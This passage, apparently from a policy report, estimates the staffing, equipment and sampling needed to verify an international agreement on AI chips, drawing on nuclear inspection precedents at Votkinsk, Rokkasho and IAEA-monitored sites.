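US consumer prices have risen about two and a half times since 1990, so the yearly cost at Votkinsk would now be roughly $25 million to $50 million. That is a few hundred times the IAEA's average budget per nuclear site. The X-ray machine cost about $40 million in 1990 dollars, including development.

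Being inspected cost the United States more than inspecting. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, and the Americans had to escort them whenever they left their quarters. The US government also reportedly spent about $100 million to keep the inspectors from picking up unrelated communications nearby. The host of an AI hub would have similar worries about model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and might want an escort for every inspector who enters a server hall. If the ratio at Magna held, 20 inspectors would need about 35 to 40 people on the host's side. The cost of those people wouldn't appear in the inspectorate's budget.

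The Congressional Budget Office also estimated the cost of the four or five portals that the planned START treaty was likely to require in the Soviet Union. It expected these to need 60 to 80 staff rotations a year, compared with 15 for the single portal at Votkinsk, so rotations would rise roughly in proportion to the number of sites. It estimated a total cost of $25 million to $75 million a year, or about $5 million to $19 million per portal, somewhat less than the $10 million to $20 million at Votkinsk.

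Equipment took much longer to arrive than people. The first inspectors started work in July 1988 with simple measuring tools, and the cameras and vehicle sensors were in use about a year later. The X-ray machine was ready only in early 1990, and the Soviet side then objected to how the Americans planned to operate it. In March, three railcars carrying missiles left unscanned. Inspectors photographed one and had its canister opened. The resident inspectors noticed the refusal at once, but only their governments could resolve it. The US secretary of state protested to his Soviet counterpart, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant and agreed on new procedures. Scanning began by the end of the month.

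### Rokkasho and the plants before it

The IAEA's experience with continuous inspection comes from reprocessing plants. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) traces how it developed. The agency first needed inspectors on duty or on call around the clock at a small plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, which could process about 30 tons of fuel a year. At the Tokai plant in Japan, which could process about 100 tons a year, it kept one inspector on each of three shifts while the plant was running and sent more for the monthly inventory.

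Keeping one inspector on each of three daily shifts takes 1,095 field days a year, about a hundred times the average for a nuclear site. Covering those shifts would take about five people. The Karlsruhe plant had less than a third of Tokai's capacity but still needed inspectors around the clock, which supports treating a continuous post as a fixed cost per hub.

According to The Japan Times (2018), the Rokkasho plant in northern Japan can process 800 tons of spent fuel a year, which would yield about 8 tons of plutonium. That is about 1,000 significant quantities of 8 kilograms, each roughly enough for a first bomb, so inspectors have to detect the loss of about 0.1% of the annual output. By comparison, a goal quantity of 1,000 chips is 5% of a hub with 20,000 chips and 1% of a hub with 100,000.

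Most of the effort at Rokkasho went into preparation. The IAEA began planning in 1987, and from 1988 to 1992 more than 50 experts from five countries and two international bodies worked out which methods could work at a plant of this size. The agency's project team had around 35 members in its final stage. Over the years, the team selected just under 100 tanks that mattered for safeguards and helped calibrate them. Inspectors followed three complete calibration runs for the most important tanks.

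The IAEA, the Japanese government and the plant's operator jointly funded the project, and other governments contributed equipment and development work. The agency and Japan have jointly run the on-site laboratory since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center, which supports the country's own inspections, also shares cameras, seals and measuring instruments with the IAEA. An agreement on AI chips could save money in the same way if the host country had its own chip inspectors. But if the host government is the suspected cheat, equipment that its staff can access is worth much less, unless the international inspectors can prove that nobody has tampered with it.

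Some of the measures were harder and more expensive than the experts had foreseen. Johnson and Ehinger (2010) report in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* that work on the software for collecting inspection data started much too late, so the operator had to change how it formatted and transmitted its declarations. They recommend that the plant, the state and the IAEA specify their data systems before construction. Construction delays also cost the inspectorate money, because it has to keep a prepared team together. Rokkasho's operator originally planned to finish in 1997 and had postponed completion 24 times by 2018.

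Many AI hubs already exist, so a chip inspectorate would have to fit its equipment into buildings not designed for it. At Tokai, inspectors found it nearly impossible to install data lines after construction. A data center should be easier, since it has many cable routes and no radioactive cells. A new hub could still save a good deal by including the inspectors' doors, cable routes and control room in its plans.

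### What carries over to a data center

Gate inspections at Votkinsk worked because missiles are big. At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles passed through the plant each week, but Soviet inspectors measured only those large enough to carry a rocket stage. An AI chip on its board fits in a backpack, so any vehicle could carry one. If inspectors at a hub spent 15 minutes on each of 450 vehicles a week, the searches would take about 5,850 hours a year, or the work of 3.4 people. One post staffed around the clock could just about handle this if vehicles arrived evenly through the day and night, but traffic would be uneven.

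The goal quantity of a thousand chips makes inspection at the gate easier. In common eight-chip servers, that many chips fill 125 machines of about 130 kilograms each, or some 16 tons of equipment, which inspectors at a loading dock are unlikely to miss. Someone who carried out three loose chips a day would also reach a thousand within a year, but random counts could find the gaps left in the racks. Inspectors therefore have to stop bulk removal at the gate and catch slow theft by counting.

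A bigger difference is that a hub's hardware is constantly replaced. A missile leaves an assembly plant once, but chips and servers move in and out of a hub throughout its life, and working chips could plausibly be smuggled out in a crate of failed ones. Inspectors therefore have to check every replacement to confirm that the outgoing chip has really failed and the incoming chip is on the register.

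Chips can be misused without anything leaving the building, so monitoring the gate, as inspectors did at Votkinsk, would not detect it. The reprocessing plants are a better model because inspectors there follow what happens inside. At Karlsruhe, they copied readings from the paper recorders of 25 selected tanks and used them to check the operator's declarations. The data came from the operator, but according to Ehinger and Johnson, it would have taken great effort to falsify several recorders consistently. Inspectors at a chip hub could likewise compare power draw, cooling and network traffic with the declared jobs. However, software could coordinate false readings far more easily than a technician could with ink and paper, so the inspectorate would need its own meters.

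A hub could also have a counterpart to Rokkasho's on-site laboratory, a room of trusted computers where inspectors could re-run declared jobs without taking the operator's code out of the building. That might make inspections acceptable to companies that would refuse to send code abroad, but the cost would recur at each hub instead of being shared through a central facility.

Future chips might do much of this work. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers a scheme in which mechanisms on the chips verify how they are used and inspectors mainly confirm that these mechanisms are present and intact. He roughly calculates that the direct cost of such inspections would be below or near what states accepted for nuclear nonproliferation. That estimate doesn't apply to a hub with resident inspectors, because it depends on chip mechanisms that researchers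 have yet to make secure. It does suggest that a hub might need resident inspectors only until those mechanisms are ready.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, would rely mainly on continuous monitoring from the beginning, including of electricity use and chip exports. Inspectors would come when something looks wrong or a state asks, and would routinely visit the most important facilities. This would be much cheaper than keeping 21 people at every hub. But although electricity data show that a hub is busy, they can't reliably distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted work. Permanent inspectors seem worth their cost as long as instruments can't make this distinction and the inspectors can help make it, which depends on whether some of them understand the workloads.

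### Pay and recruitment

Inspectors with AI expertise are expensive. Andersson Sundén and his coauthors put the pay of inspectors at the IAEA and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, but senior machine-learning engineers who work on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have fewer well-paid alternatives in their fields, while the companies under inspection would readily hire a good AI inspector.

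The gap matters for only some of the posts. At nuclear inspectors' pay, the two continuous posts at the smaller hub would cost between $0.8 million and $1.3 million a year in salaries, about as much as the worked example in the first section allowed for all of a site's fixed costs. The effect of higher pay for the three workload reviewers is easy to calculate if everyone else on the team of 21 earns $130,000:

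| Pay of each workload reviewer | Salaries for 3 reviewers | Salaries for the other 18 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130,000 | $0.4 million | $2.3 million | $2.7 million |
| $500,000 | $1.5 million | $2.3 million | $3.8 million |
| $3 million | $9.0 million | $2.3 million | $11.3 million |

The last row is an extreme case. Reviewers have to recognize a disguised training run, which doesn't require the skills to design the next leading model, but they would need current knowledge of the field. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the procedures of the 1997 chemical weapons treaty largely still hold, while AI capabilities change within 6 to 24 months. Inspectors would therefore need regular retraining, which would take them away from their posts.

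Governments have found ways to staff inspections despite low official salaries. The Rokkasho project team included specialists from the United States, France, Germany, Britain and Japan who served as "cost-free experts", meaning staff whom states provide to the IAEA at their own expense. At Votkinsk, the US government hired a contractor, and the Congressional Budget Office assumed costs of $500 a day for contractor staff and $250 for military personnel. A chip inspectorate could borrow reviewers from national laboratories and universities. It could also borrow them from AI companies, but then competitors would be reading each other's code.

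### Inspectors who grow too close to their hosts

Resident inspectors see the same guards and engineers every day, perhaps for years. They may start to accept explanations they would have questioned in their first week, or hesitate to report a friend. At Votkinsk, inspectors and their hosts formed lasting friendships, and The Moscow Times (2012) lists marriages among the treaty's unexpected results. The Soviet Defense Ministry had hired a group of young women with language degrees to work at the portal. These relationships show how quickly people from two sides that distrusted each other could become attached, though they don't show that any inspector overlooked anything.

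An inspector's assigned duties can also divide their loyalties. At a commercial reprocessing plant in West Valley, New York, the US Atomic Energy Commission's resident inspector enforced its safeguards rules. Much of the fuel belonged to the commission, so he also monitored its contract with the plant. According to Ehinger and Johnson, he was as much a contract monitor as an inspector. At an AI hub, the conflict would more likely come from the job market. An inspector who earns $130,000 and hopes for a $500,000 job has a reason not to annoy the company that might offer it. Banning inspectors from working for an inspected company for some years after they leave would help, but it would also discourage the people the inspectorate needs from applying.

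Keeping inspectors at a site all year usually means rotating them. For the first 16 months at Votkinsk, two American colonels alternated as head of the team every three or four weeks. Later heads served for one to three months at a time, according to a list from the Federation of American Scientists. Several of them returned, so the incoming head often already knew the site. One lieutenant colonel held the post four times between December 1989 and February 1991.

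Both governments also restricted contact. The Americans lived on about 2.5 acres and could leave only under escort, after asking 24 hours ahead. Soviet inspectors in Utah could speak at service clubs and go to sports events, but not visit private homes. Such rules would be hard to impose on civilian specialists with other job offers.

Frequent staff changes reduce experience as well as adding expense. Ehinger and Johnson describe the IAEA's constantly changing staff as a challenge for the long project at Rokkasho, which had five heads between 1991 and 2006. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years of service, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say this already causes it to lose expertise. Handovers also take staff time. If two people overlap for two days at the end of every three-week stay, the post needs almost 10 percent more staff. With two-year postings and a month of overlap, it needs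 about 4 percent more.

Longer postings are cheaper and suit people with families, so a chip inspectorate would probably choose them and rely on safeguards other than short postings. Headquarters could draw the random samples of chips itself and receive a direct copy of all sensor data, so that no resident inspector could hide a discrepancy alone. It could also pair inspectors from different countries on each shift. An inspectorate with several hubs in one region could move people between them every year or two and keep their skills, whereas one with a single hub there would have to send them much farther away or lose those skills.

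## How cheaply can many small sites be watched by sensors and occasional visits?

A site with 2,000 chips would need ten resident inspectors just to staff one gate and one camera room around the clock. An inspectorate with hundreds of such sites would have to rely on instruments and send people only occasionally. The IAEA has done this at some facilities since the late 1990s. In 2023, it received data remotely from 165 of the 724 facilities under safeguards, or about 23 percent.

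### How the IAEA watches a building without an inspector

Inspectors first count or measure the material at a site and compare it with the operator's records. They leave equipment behind so that they can still rely on that result at the next visit. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge". If nothing has entered or left a sealed store since the last count, inspectors don't have to repeat it.

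The simplest device is a seal, which shows whether someone has opened a container but doesn't prevent them from doing so. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to send its traditional metal seals back to headquarters for examination. The agency is replacing these with seals that inspectors can check on site. Electronic seals also record when someone opens them. For stores with many containers, the agency has begun to use a laser curtain, which detects anything that crosses into a defined area, so inspectors don't have to seal each container separately. According to the IAEA, five facilities in four states had one by the end of 2024.

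Cameras in tamper-indicating housings record what happens around the sealed items. Unattended instruments, such as radiation detectors, detect whether nuclear material has passed a certain point. At some storage sites the agency uses two independent systems, so that one broken device doesn't interrupt continuity of knowledge.

At a connected facility, the equipment signs and encrypts its data and sends them to headquarters or a regional office. At other facilities, inspectors collect the data when they visit. A connection saves inspectors that task and lets technicians notice a failing instrument early. Software then searches the data for events that need a closer look. In 2024 and 2025 the agency approved deep-learning image analysis for seven facilities in Canada, and it reports that this substantially reduces the time inspectors spend on review.

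Reviewers compare what remains with the operator's declared movements. If a crane moved on a day when the operator declared no transfer, or if a camera went dark for an hour, they ask for an explanation and look for other data covering the same period. If that doesn't resolve the question, an inspector has to visit the site. Inspectors also return periodically when nothing seems wrong, because instruments can only detect changes since the last count and would not reveal a mistake in it.

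### What the equipment costs

The IAEA reports the total cost of its safeguards equipment but not the prices of individual cameras or seals. In mid-2025 its safeguards department had about 55,600 active items, which had cost more than €259 million, or about €4,700 each. The items include laboratory instruments, office computers and software, so this average is only a rough guide to the cost of a monitoring device.

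Suppose a small AI chip site needs 20 instruments at that average price. They would cost €94,000 to buy, or €9,400 a year if they last ten years. Installation, the data line and upkeep would cost extra. If each instrument breaks down once in that time, a site averages two breakdowns a year, and 1,000 such sites have 2,000. If each breakdown needed a separate repair trip, the number of trips would be almost two-thirds of all the visits the IAEA made in 2023.

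The inspectorate can avoid most of these trips by installing spare instruments, so that a repair can wait until the next planned visit. The IAEA takes roughly this approach. Its cameras, electronic seals and unattended instruments were more than 99.9 percent reliable in 2024–25, which it attributes to redundancy, modular design and preventive maintenance. The agency calculates this figure from failures per use, so the figure doesn't measure how often a working instrument gives a false alarm.

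Replacing equipment is a recurring expense. The IAEA has almost finished replacing a generation of end-of-life cameras, and it expects that from the late 2020s, replacing its equipment will take more money than governments have contributed for this in the past. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* lists wider remote monitoring among the priorities for which the agency seeks outside support. A chip inspectorate that bought its first cameras with voluntary contributions would have the same difficulty replacing them some years later, at every site at about the same time.

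### Fewer, less predictable visits

Random visits save work because an operator who could be inspected at any time has to be ready all the time. In a country with 12 reactors, quarterly visits to each add up to 48 a year. If inspectors instead visit every reactor once a year to check the inventory and make four extra visits at random across the whole group, the total is 16. However, the chance of catching a violation differs between the two schedules.

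The agency made such a change in the early 2000s, when it ended routine quarterly inspections at light-water reactors. Cooley and colleagues attribute the reductions in field days to longer permitted detection times, less intensive checks and more random inspections of less sensitive material. The change at these reactors saved several hundred field days. If that means 300 to 900 days, the saving equals 2 to 6 percent of the agency's field days in 2023.

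These changes depend on the agency concluding that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. To reach that conclusion, it must look for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones, which can take several years of extra work. In 2023 it reached the conclusion for 74 of 190 states. An AI chip inspectorate should therefore expect to visit more often in its early years, and to reduce visits only once it has some confidence that a state isn't hiding chips.

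A chip inspectorate couldn't extend its detection times as the IAEA did, because diverted chips, unlike used reactor fuel, need no processing and could finish a prohibited training run within days. A random visit once a year could deter a slow theft, but sensors would have to detect a faster one within days.

Short-notice visits also require a way into the building, since a small data center may have no staff on site at night, or none at all. An operator could give inspectors their own access code, with cameras recording what they do, or station a caretaker within an hour's drive. Otherwise, inspectors have to ask the operator for a key, which gives advance warning of the visit.

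### Shorter trips

Inspectors spend much of their year travelling to sites. According to Cooley and colleagues, the IAEA's offices in Toronto and Tokyo have doubled the number of inspection days each inspector can do. They also report fewer equipment shipments, more use of each instrument and better reliability.

Regional offices could greatly reduce the number of inspectors needed. If two inspectors spend two days on a yearly visit to each of 1,000 small sites, the visits take 4,000 field days. At 50 field days per inspector a year, roughly the IAEA average, that requires 80 inspectors. If regional offices double the figure to 100, it requires 40. The offices add the cost of rent and managers, and they help only where enough sites are within reach, so forty sites scattered over ten countries would benefit much less than forty around one city.

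Operators can also help. One operator coordinated work at three nuclear facilities for a single inspection team. A company with 20 small AI chip sites in one region could do the same by keeping its inventories in one format and having guides ready at each site.

But this kind of coordination makes visits more predictable. When a team arrives at the first of three neighboring sites, staff at the other two can guess that they are next. If inspectors check only labels, the operator could move the same servers from building to building ahead of the team and have them counted three times. This would be harder with nuclear fuel, which is heavy and radioactive. The inspectorate could prevent it by testing each chip's secret key, by sealing all three sites before counting at any of them, or by occasionally sending three teams at once. Simultaneous visits lose the saving from coordination, but a few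 a year might be enough to deter operators from moving servers.

### Why field days still rose

IAEA figures for 2018, 2022 and 2023 show that inspectors' days in the field have not fallen as remote monitoring has spread, although one might expect them to if remote monitoring saves inspection effort.

| | 2018 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities monitored remotely | 137 | 159 | 165 |
| Cameras | 1,563 | 1,414 | 1,376 |
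| Seals | 24,800 | 25,600 | 26,000 |
| Visits | 3,011 | 2,975 | 3,136 |
| Field days | 13,612 | 14,066 | 14,302 |

From 2018 to 2023, the number of remotely monitored facilities rose by 20 percent and field days rose by 5 percent. The number of nuclear sites grew by 4 percent and the amount of material by 11 percent, so field days per site hardly changed and field days per significant quantity fell by about 5 percent.

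The savings could be real but too small to see in these totals. Suppose each of the 28 facilities added since 2018 saved ten field days a year. Without those savings, the 2023 total would have been 14,582 field days instead of 14,302, a difference of 2 percent. The agency estimated that remote monitoring saved a similar amount in 2010, about 277 person-days of inspection.

Total field days also depend mainly on how many inspectors the agency employs, and its nearly flat budget leaves little room to hire more. An inspector who no longer has to collect data from a reactor can spend that time at a new facility, in Iran, or on access under the additional protocol, without changing the total. The benefit is then more or better verification, which the agency has no agreed way to measure.

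Cooley and colleagues write that technology has produced substantial savings, but also that better instruments don't seem to have a significant effect on efficiency. The second claim rests on an index that divides the regular safeguards budget by the number of states for which the IAEA draws conclusions. The index rose from €0.63 million per state in 2010 to €0.78 million in 2019, before adjusting for inflation. Governments decide the budget, and the number of states rose only from 175 to 183. Even a camera that halved the work at every reactor would not change the index unless governments then cut the budget.

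The index is weak evidence that equipment doesn't help. But the recorded savings are a few hundred days each, in a system that uses about 14,000. The IAEA's record therefore doesn't support expecting sensors to cut inspection effort at small sites by 90 percent. The best test would compare field days at the same facilities before and after the agency connected them.

A chip inspectorate might do better because it would have no established routine of visits and could plan from the start for one visit a year, with instruments in between. The IAEA mostly adds instruments to facilities that it already has a legal duty to inspect. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, it recently approved remote transmission as a routine part of its approach to light-water reactors.

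### Cameras and meters for chips

A small AI chip site is easier to film than most nuclear facilities. A site with 2,000 chips needs 250 of the common eight-chip servers, which fit in one hall. The servers stay in place for years, so software can compare each picture with the last and flag any open rack or missing server.

Between hardware renewals, most legitimate chip movements are for repairs, about nine chips a year at a site of 2,000. If the racks are sealed, the operator has to break a seal for each repair while an inspector watches, in person or by video. It is cheaper to leave broken machines in place until the next visit. With quarterly visits, a failed chip waits six weeks on average. Even if each failure stops a whole server of eight chips, the site loses an average of only nine chips' worth of capacity, or 0.45 percent. Operators might well accept that loss in return for fewer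 visits from inspectors.

A power meter can detect the removal of many chips, but not of a few. At about one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, the site's 2,000 chips draw 2 megawatts. Removing 1,000 chips would halve that. Removing ten would reduce it by only 0.5 percent, which normal changes in workload would hide. Meters are most reliable where chips are supposed to be off, because any large draw is then suspicious.

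A site's outside network connection matters if a developer tries to join many small sites into one prohibited training run, because the sites would have to exchange updates to the model. For example, a model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending all of them once over a line of one gigabit per second takes almost four and a half hours. Sending text to users requires far less capacity. If each of 2,000 chips produced 4,000 bytes of text a second, the site would send 64 megabits a second, about 6 percent of the line's capacity.

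An inspectorate could therefore install a device that limits the traffic, or one that measures it and reports unusual volumes. Developers can compress their updates and exchange them less often, so the limit would have to be well below what an ordinary training run uses. A site that serves images or video, or moves large scientific data sets, would need a higher limit, which would also leave more room for hidden training. The device helps only if it covers every connection, so inspectors would have to look for additional lines and wireless links when they visit.

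### Location checks built into chips

A location check by signal delay needs no equipment at the site, only servers at known places and chips that answer with their secret keys. The signal travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip can be no farther away than

distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If the answer arrives after two milliseconds, the chip is within about 200 kilometers. Network delays can make a chip appear farther away than it is, but not closer. To make it appear closer, someone would have to extract the key from the chip and put it in a device near the server.

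Timing a chip's replies to a server is precise enough to show that the chip hasn't left for another continent, and using several servers can perhaps show that it is still in the same country. It can't show that the chip is in the right building, because a chip moved to a hidden hall 50 kilometers away and connected there might still answer in time. Export controls mainly concern the country, so the check suits them well. An agreement that limits training also needs cameras or seals to confirm that the chip stays in its rack.

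The check's cost hardly depends on the number of sites, which is an advantage when there are many small ones. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The same servers would cover ten hubs or 1,000 small sites in the same regions, and divided among 1,000 sites, the cost is $2,500 to $12,500 per site a year.

The check also lets the inspectorate add up missing chips across a country. Suppose that 200,000 chips answer every day and that 0.45 percent of them, or 900, fail each year. If a failed chip stays silent for 30 days until the operator replaces it and an inspector confirms the failure, about 74 chips are silent at any moment. A thief who took ten chips from each of 100 small sites would hardly change the number answering at any one site, but the national total of silent chips would jump from about 74 to more than 1,000. The operators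 could claim that the missing chips had broken, but they would then have to produce the broken chips.

Of these devices, cameras, seals and electricity meters are already mature products, and inspectors would mostly have to adapt them to server halls. Delay measurement requires software on the chips as well as the servers. It also depends on keys staying secret from the chip's owner, who is the suspected cheat and can open the chip in a laboratory. As of 2025, tamper-proof enclosures, which could protect the servers at small sites between visits, still had to be developed. Baker and colleagues expect ways around such devices, and these matter more at a small site than at a hub because nobody is there to notice an attempt. For now, an inspectorate could use remote methods to confirm with some confidence where chips are, but it would be less certain about what they do.

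### Fourteen alarms a day

If an inspectorate watches 5,000 small sites and each gives one false alarm a year, it will receive about 14 false alarms a day. With 20 instruments per site, this rate assumes that each instrument gives a false alarm only once in 20 years. If each instrument gave one a year, the inspectorate would receive about 274 a day.

The staff time needed for an alarm depends on how the inspectorate resolves it. A reviewer who needs two hours to check other data and call the operator can handle about 850 alarms a year, so 5,000 alarms require six reviewers. Trips take far more staff time. The table assumes that two inspectors spend two days on each trip, including travel, and that each inspector does 50 field days a year, or 100 if based at a regional office.

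| Share of the 5,000 alarms that need a trip | Field days a year | Inspectors at 50 days each | Inspectors at 100 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 2,000 | 40 | 20 |
| All | 20,000 | 400 | 200 |

If every alarm required a trip, false alarms alone would take more field days than the IAEA uses for all its work. False alarms would be less of a problem at hubs. Ten hubs with 500 instruments each would have as many instruments as 250 small sites, but resident inspectors could walk over and check each alarm.

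The inspectorate can reduce false alarms by responding only when two kinds of sensor both raise an alarm, but it will then miss more real removals. Suppose a camera and a door sensor fail independently, and each gives a false alarm on 1 percent of days and detects 90 percent of real removals.

| When the system raises an alarm | False alarms a day at 5,000 sites | Real removals noticed |
|---|---|---|
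| One sensor reacts, and there is no other | 50 | 90% |
| Either of two sensors reacts | about 100 | 99% |
| Both sensors react | 0.5 | 81% |

A sensible procedure would record an event when either sensor reacts and let software or a reviewer decide which events deserve attention. It would also have to record an event when a sensor stops sending a signal, because cutting the cable is the easiest way to keep a sensor from reacting.

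Real sensors don't fail independently. A power failure disables the camera and the door sensor together, and a damaged regional data line can cut off a hundred sites at once. The inspectorate can't send a hundred teams, but it could have the instruments record on their own batteries and deliver the data when the line returns. This resolves most such alarms without a visit, though an outage that outlasts the batteries leaves a gap in the record.

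A cheating operator can also use false alarms as cover. If real violations occur once in ten years, only one in about 50,000 alarms is real, and reviewers will get used to harmless explanations. An operator who plans to remove chips could cause harmless faults at one door for months, then take the chips out through it. To make this risky, the inspectorate could visit after a random share of alarms, even when the explanation sounds convincing, and examine any site with far more alarms than similar ones. These checks add trips, so the safer procedure for clearing alarms costs more.

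### When the host removes the cameras

Remote monitoring works only as long as the host allows the equipment to stay, provides power and lets technicians repair it. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the IAEA had cameras and other devices at places that ordinary safeguards don't cover, including workshops that made parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Iran stopped implementing this extra monitoring in February 2021. For a time, the cameras kept recording, but Iran held on to the data. In June 2022, Iran had the monitoring equipment installed under the agreement removed, including 27 cameras.

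The IAEA therefore lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges and key parts Iran was making. New cameras could have recorded later production, but they could not have shown what workshops had made in the meantime or where it had gone. In September 2025, the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA's board described Iran as still not allowing verification and monitoring under the 2015 agreement.

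War then interrupted the ordinary inspections as well. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities between June 13 and 24, 2025, and the United States did so on June 22 (IAEA, 2026). In November 2025 the head of the IAEA (2025) welcomed renewed access, with advance notice, to almost all the undamaged facilities. He still urged Iran to allow access to the damaged ones and to its stocks of enriched uranium, whose status he called urgent.

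North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2009. Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* explains that outsiders have since had to rely on satellite images, airborne radioactive particles and seismic data. These can reveal a running reactor or a test explosion, but they can't replace an on-site count of stored material.

Cameras can also keep working when people can't get in. During the war in Ukraine, remote data helped the IAEA maintain continuity of knowledge at facilities its inspectors had trouble reaching. Instruments therefore help when the host doesn't want the obstacles to access, but they protect poorly against deliberate obstruction by the host.

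After a break in monitoring, an AI chip inspectorate could recover part of its knowledge more easily than the IAEA could in Iran. Chips come from a small number of manufacturers and have serial numbers, so inspectors could recount them and check them against the register. But if a full recount takes eight field days per site, 1,000 sites would need 8,000, more than half the number the IAEA uses worldwide in a year. Inspectors also couldn't tell from a recount what the chips had computed during the break, and two weeks could be enough for a prohibited run.

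An agreement could require the host to switch off the chips at any site where monitoring fails, until inspectors restore it. This would shift some of the burden of a monitoring gap to the host and give honest operators a strong reason to keep the cameras running and report faults quickly. The rule would have to allow short outages, or a broken cable could shut down a hospital's computers. It also wouldn't stop a government that had decided to leave the agreement. But if the chips kept drawing power after the cameras failed, other governments would have a clear breach to respond to, provided they could measure the power from outside the site.

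## How many visits are needed to catch a violation?

Even with good sensors, inspectors have to visit some sites to check that the instruments and chips match what the operator declares. Suppose one of 1,000 equal sites has lost its chips and inspectors visit 100 sites chosen at random. They have a 10 percent chance of visiting that site. In general, if one of N sites is in violation and inspectors visit n of them at random, the probability of detection is n/N. A 90 percent chance takes 900 visits at 1,000 sites and 9,000 visits at 10,000 sites, so the number of visits needed grows in proportion to the number of sites.

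That calculation assumes that one site holds enough chips to matter. If a cheater has to empty several sites to collect the goal quantity, inspectors only need to find one of them. Call the number of emptied sites r. The first visit misses them all with probability (N − r)/N, the second with probability (N − r − 1)/(N − 1), and so on, which gives

detection probability = 1 − (N − r)/N × (N − r − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − r − n + 1)/(N − n + 1).

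Finding n from this formula takes trial and error, so nuclear inspectors use a shortcut. Each emptied site escapes a sample of n with probability 1 − n/N. If the r sites escape independently of one another, all of them escape with probability (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to b, the chance of missing the violation that the inspectorate is willing to accept, gives

n = N × (1 − b^(1/r)).

The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives this formula for sampling items from a group of similar ones, such as fuel assemblies. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* describes it as an approximation of the exact formula. It also works for sampling sites.

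### One million chips

Suppose an agreement covers one million chips and the goal quantity is 50,000, or 5 percent of them. If the chips are split among 1,000 sites of 1,000 each, a cheater has to empty 50 sites. If they are split among 10,000 sites of 100 each, it has to empty 500. For a 90 percent detection probability (b = 0.1), the shortcut gives 46 visits in both cases, while the exact formula gives 44 for 1,000 sites and 45 for 10,000.

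| Equal sites | Chips per site | Sites with missing chips | Visits for 90% detection | Share of sites visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 20 | 50,000 | 1 | 18 | 90% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5 | 37 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 44 | 4.4% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 500 | 45 | 0.45% |

With 100 or more sites, the required number of visits barely depends on the number of sites. One site in 20 is empty however small the sites are, so each visit has about a 5 percent chance of finding an empty site, and the probability that 45 visits find none is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10 percent. For the same reason, an opinion poll in a large country doesn't need a much bigger sample than one in a small country.

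With fewer than 20 sites, each site holds at least one goal quantity, so a cheater needs only one site, and the number of visits required rises in proportion to the number of sites. It levels off only after the average site holds less than one goal quantity. For 90 percent detection, the ceiling is about 2.3 visits per goal quantity in the total stock, which here is 2.3 × 20 = 46 visits.

The size of the goal quantity therefore matters far more than the number of sites. If the goal quantity is 1,000 chips instead of 50,000, the same million chips contain 1,000 goal quantities. The inspectorate then needs 90 visits for 100 sites, 900 for 1,000 sites and about 2,060 for 10,000 sites, with a ceiling of about 2,300 however many sites there are. For the country from the first section, with 200,000 chips and a goal quantity of 1,000, the number of visits also still rises with the number of sites,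 from 9 for 10 hubs to 90 for 100 small sites.

A goal quantity of 50,000 chips could perhaps work for a fairly permissive agreement with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not for an agreement with a limit of 10²⁴. At the rate from the first section, 50,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six hours and 10²⁶ in about 23 days.

### What the IAEA tries to detect, and how soon

The IAEA bases its goals on the time and material a state would need to make a bomb. The amount of material, called a significant quantity, includes what would be lost in processing, so it is larger than the amount in the finished weapon. The conversion time is the agency's estimate of how long a well-prepared state would need to turn diverted material into a bomb's metal parts.

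| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Metal of uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | as above | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Either material in used fuel | as above | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

Under the agency's traditional criteria, the inspection goal for a facility has two parts. The quantity part concerns the loss of a significant quantity over an accounting period, including a gradual loss. The timeliness part concerns a sudden loss. The agency uses the conversion time to decide how quickly it must notice one, so it has to check plutonium metal much more often than low-enriched uranium. Diverted chips need no conversion, so they would belong at the top of this table or above it.

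The IAEA commonly samples with a target detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 percent, according to its glossary. For the 1,000 sites with 50 empty ones, that means 5, 14 or 44 visits. An inspectorate could cut its visits by two-thirds by accepting a 50 percent chance of detection instead of 90 percent. That might be reasonable where sensors also monitor the sites, or where the chips will stay missing for months, so inspectors have more chances to catch the violation on later visits.

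### A few chips from every site

A cheater might take 50 chips from each of the 1,000 sites to avoid leaving any hall empty. The IAEA calls removal in many small amounts "protracted diversion". Because a chip can't be partly missing, checking a random sample of serial numbers is enough to detect this kind of removal.

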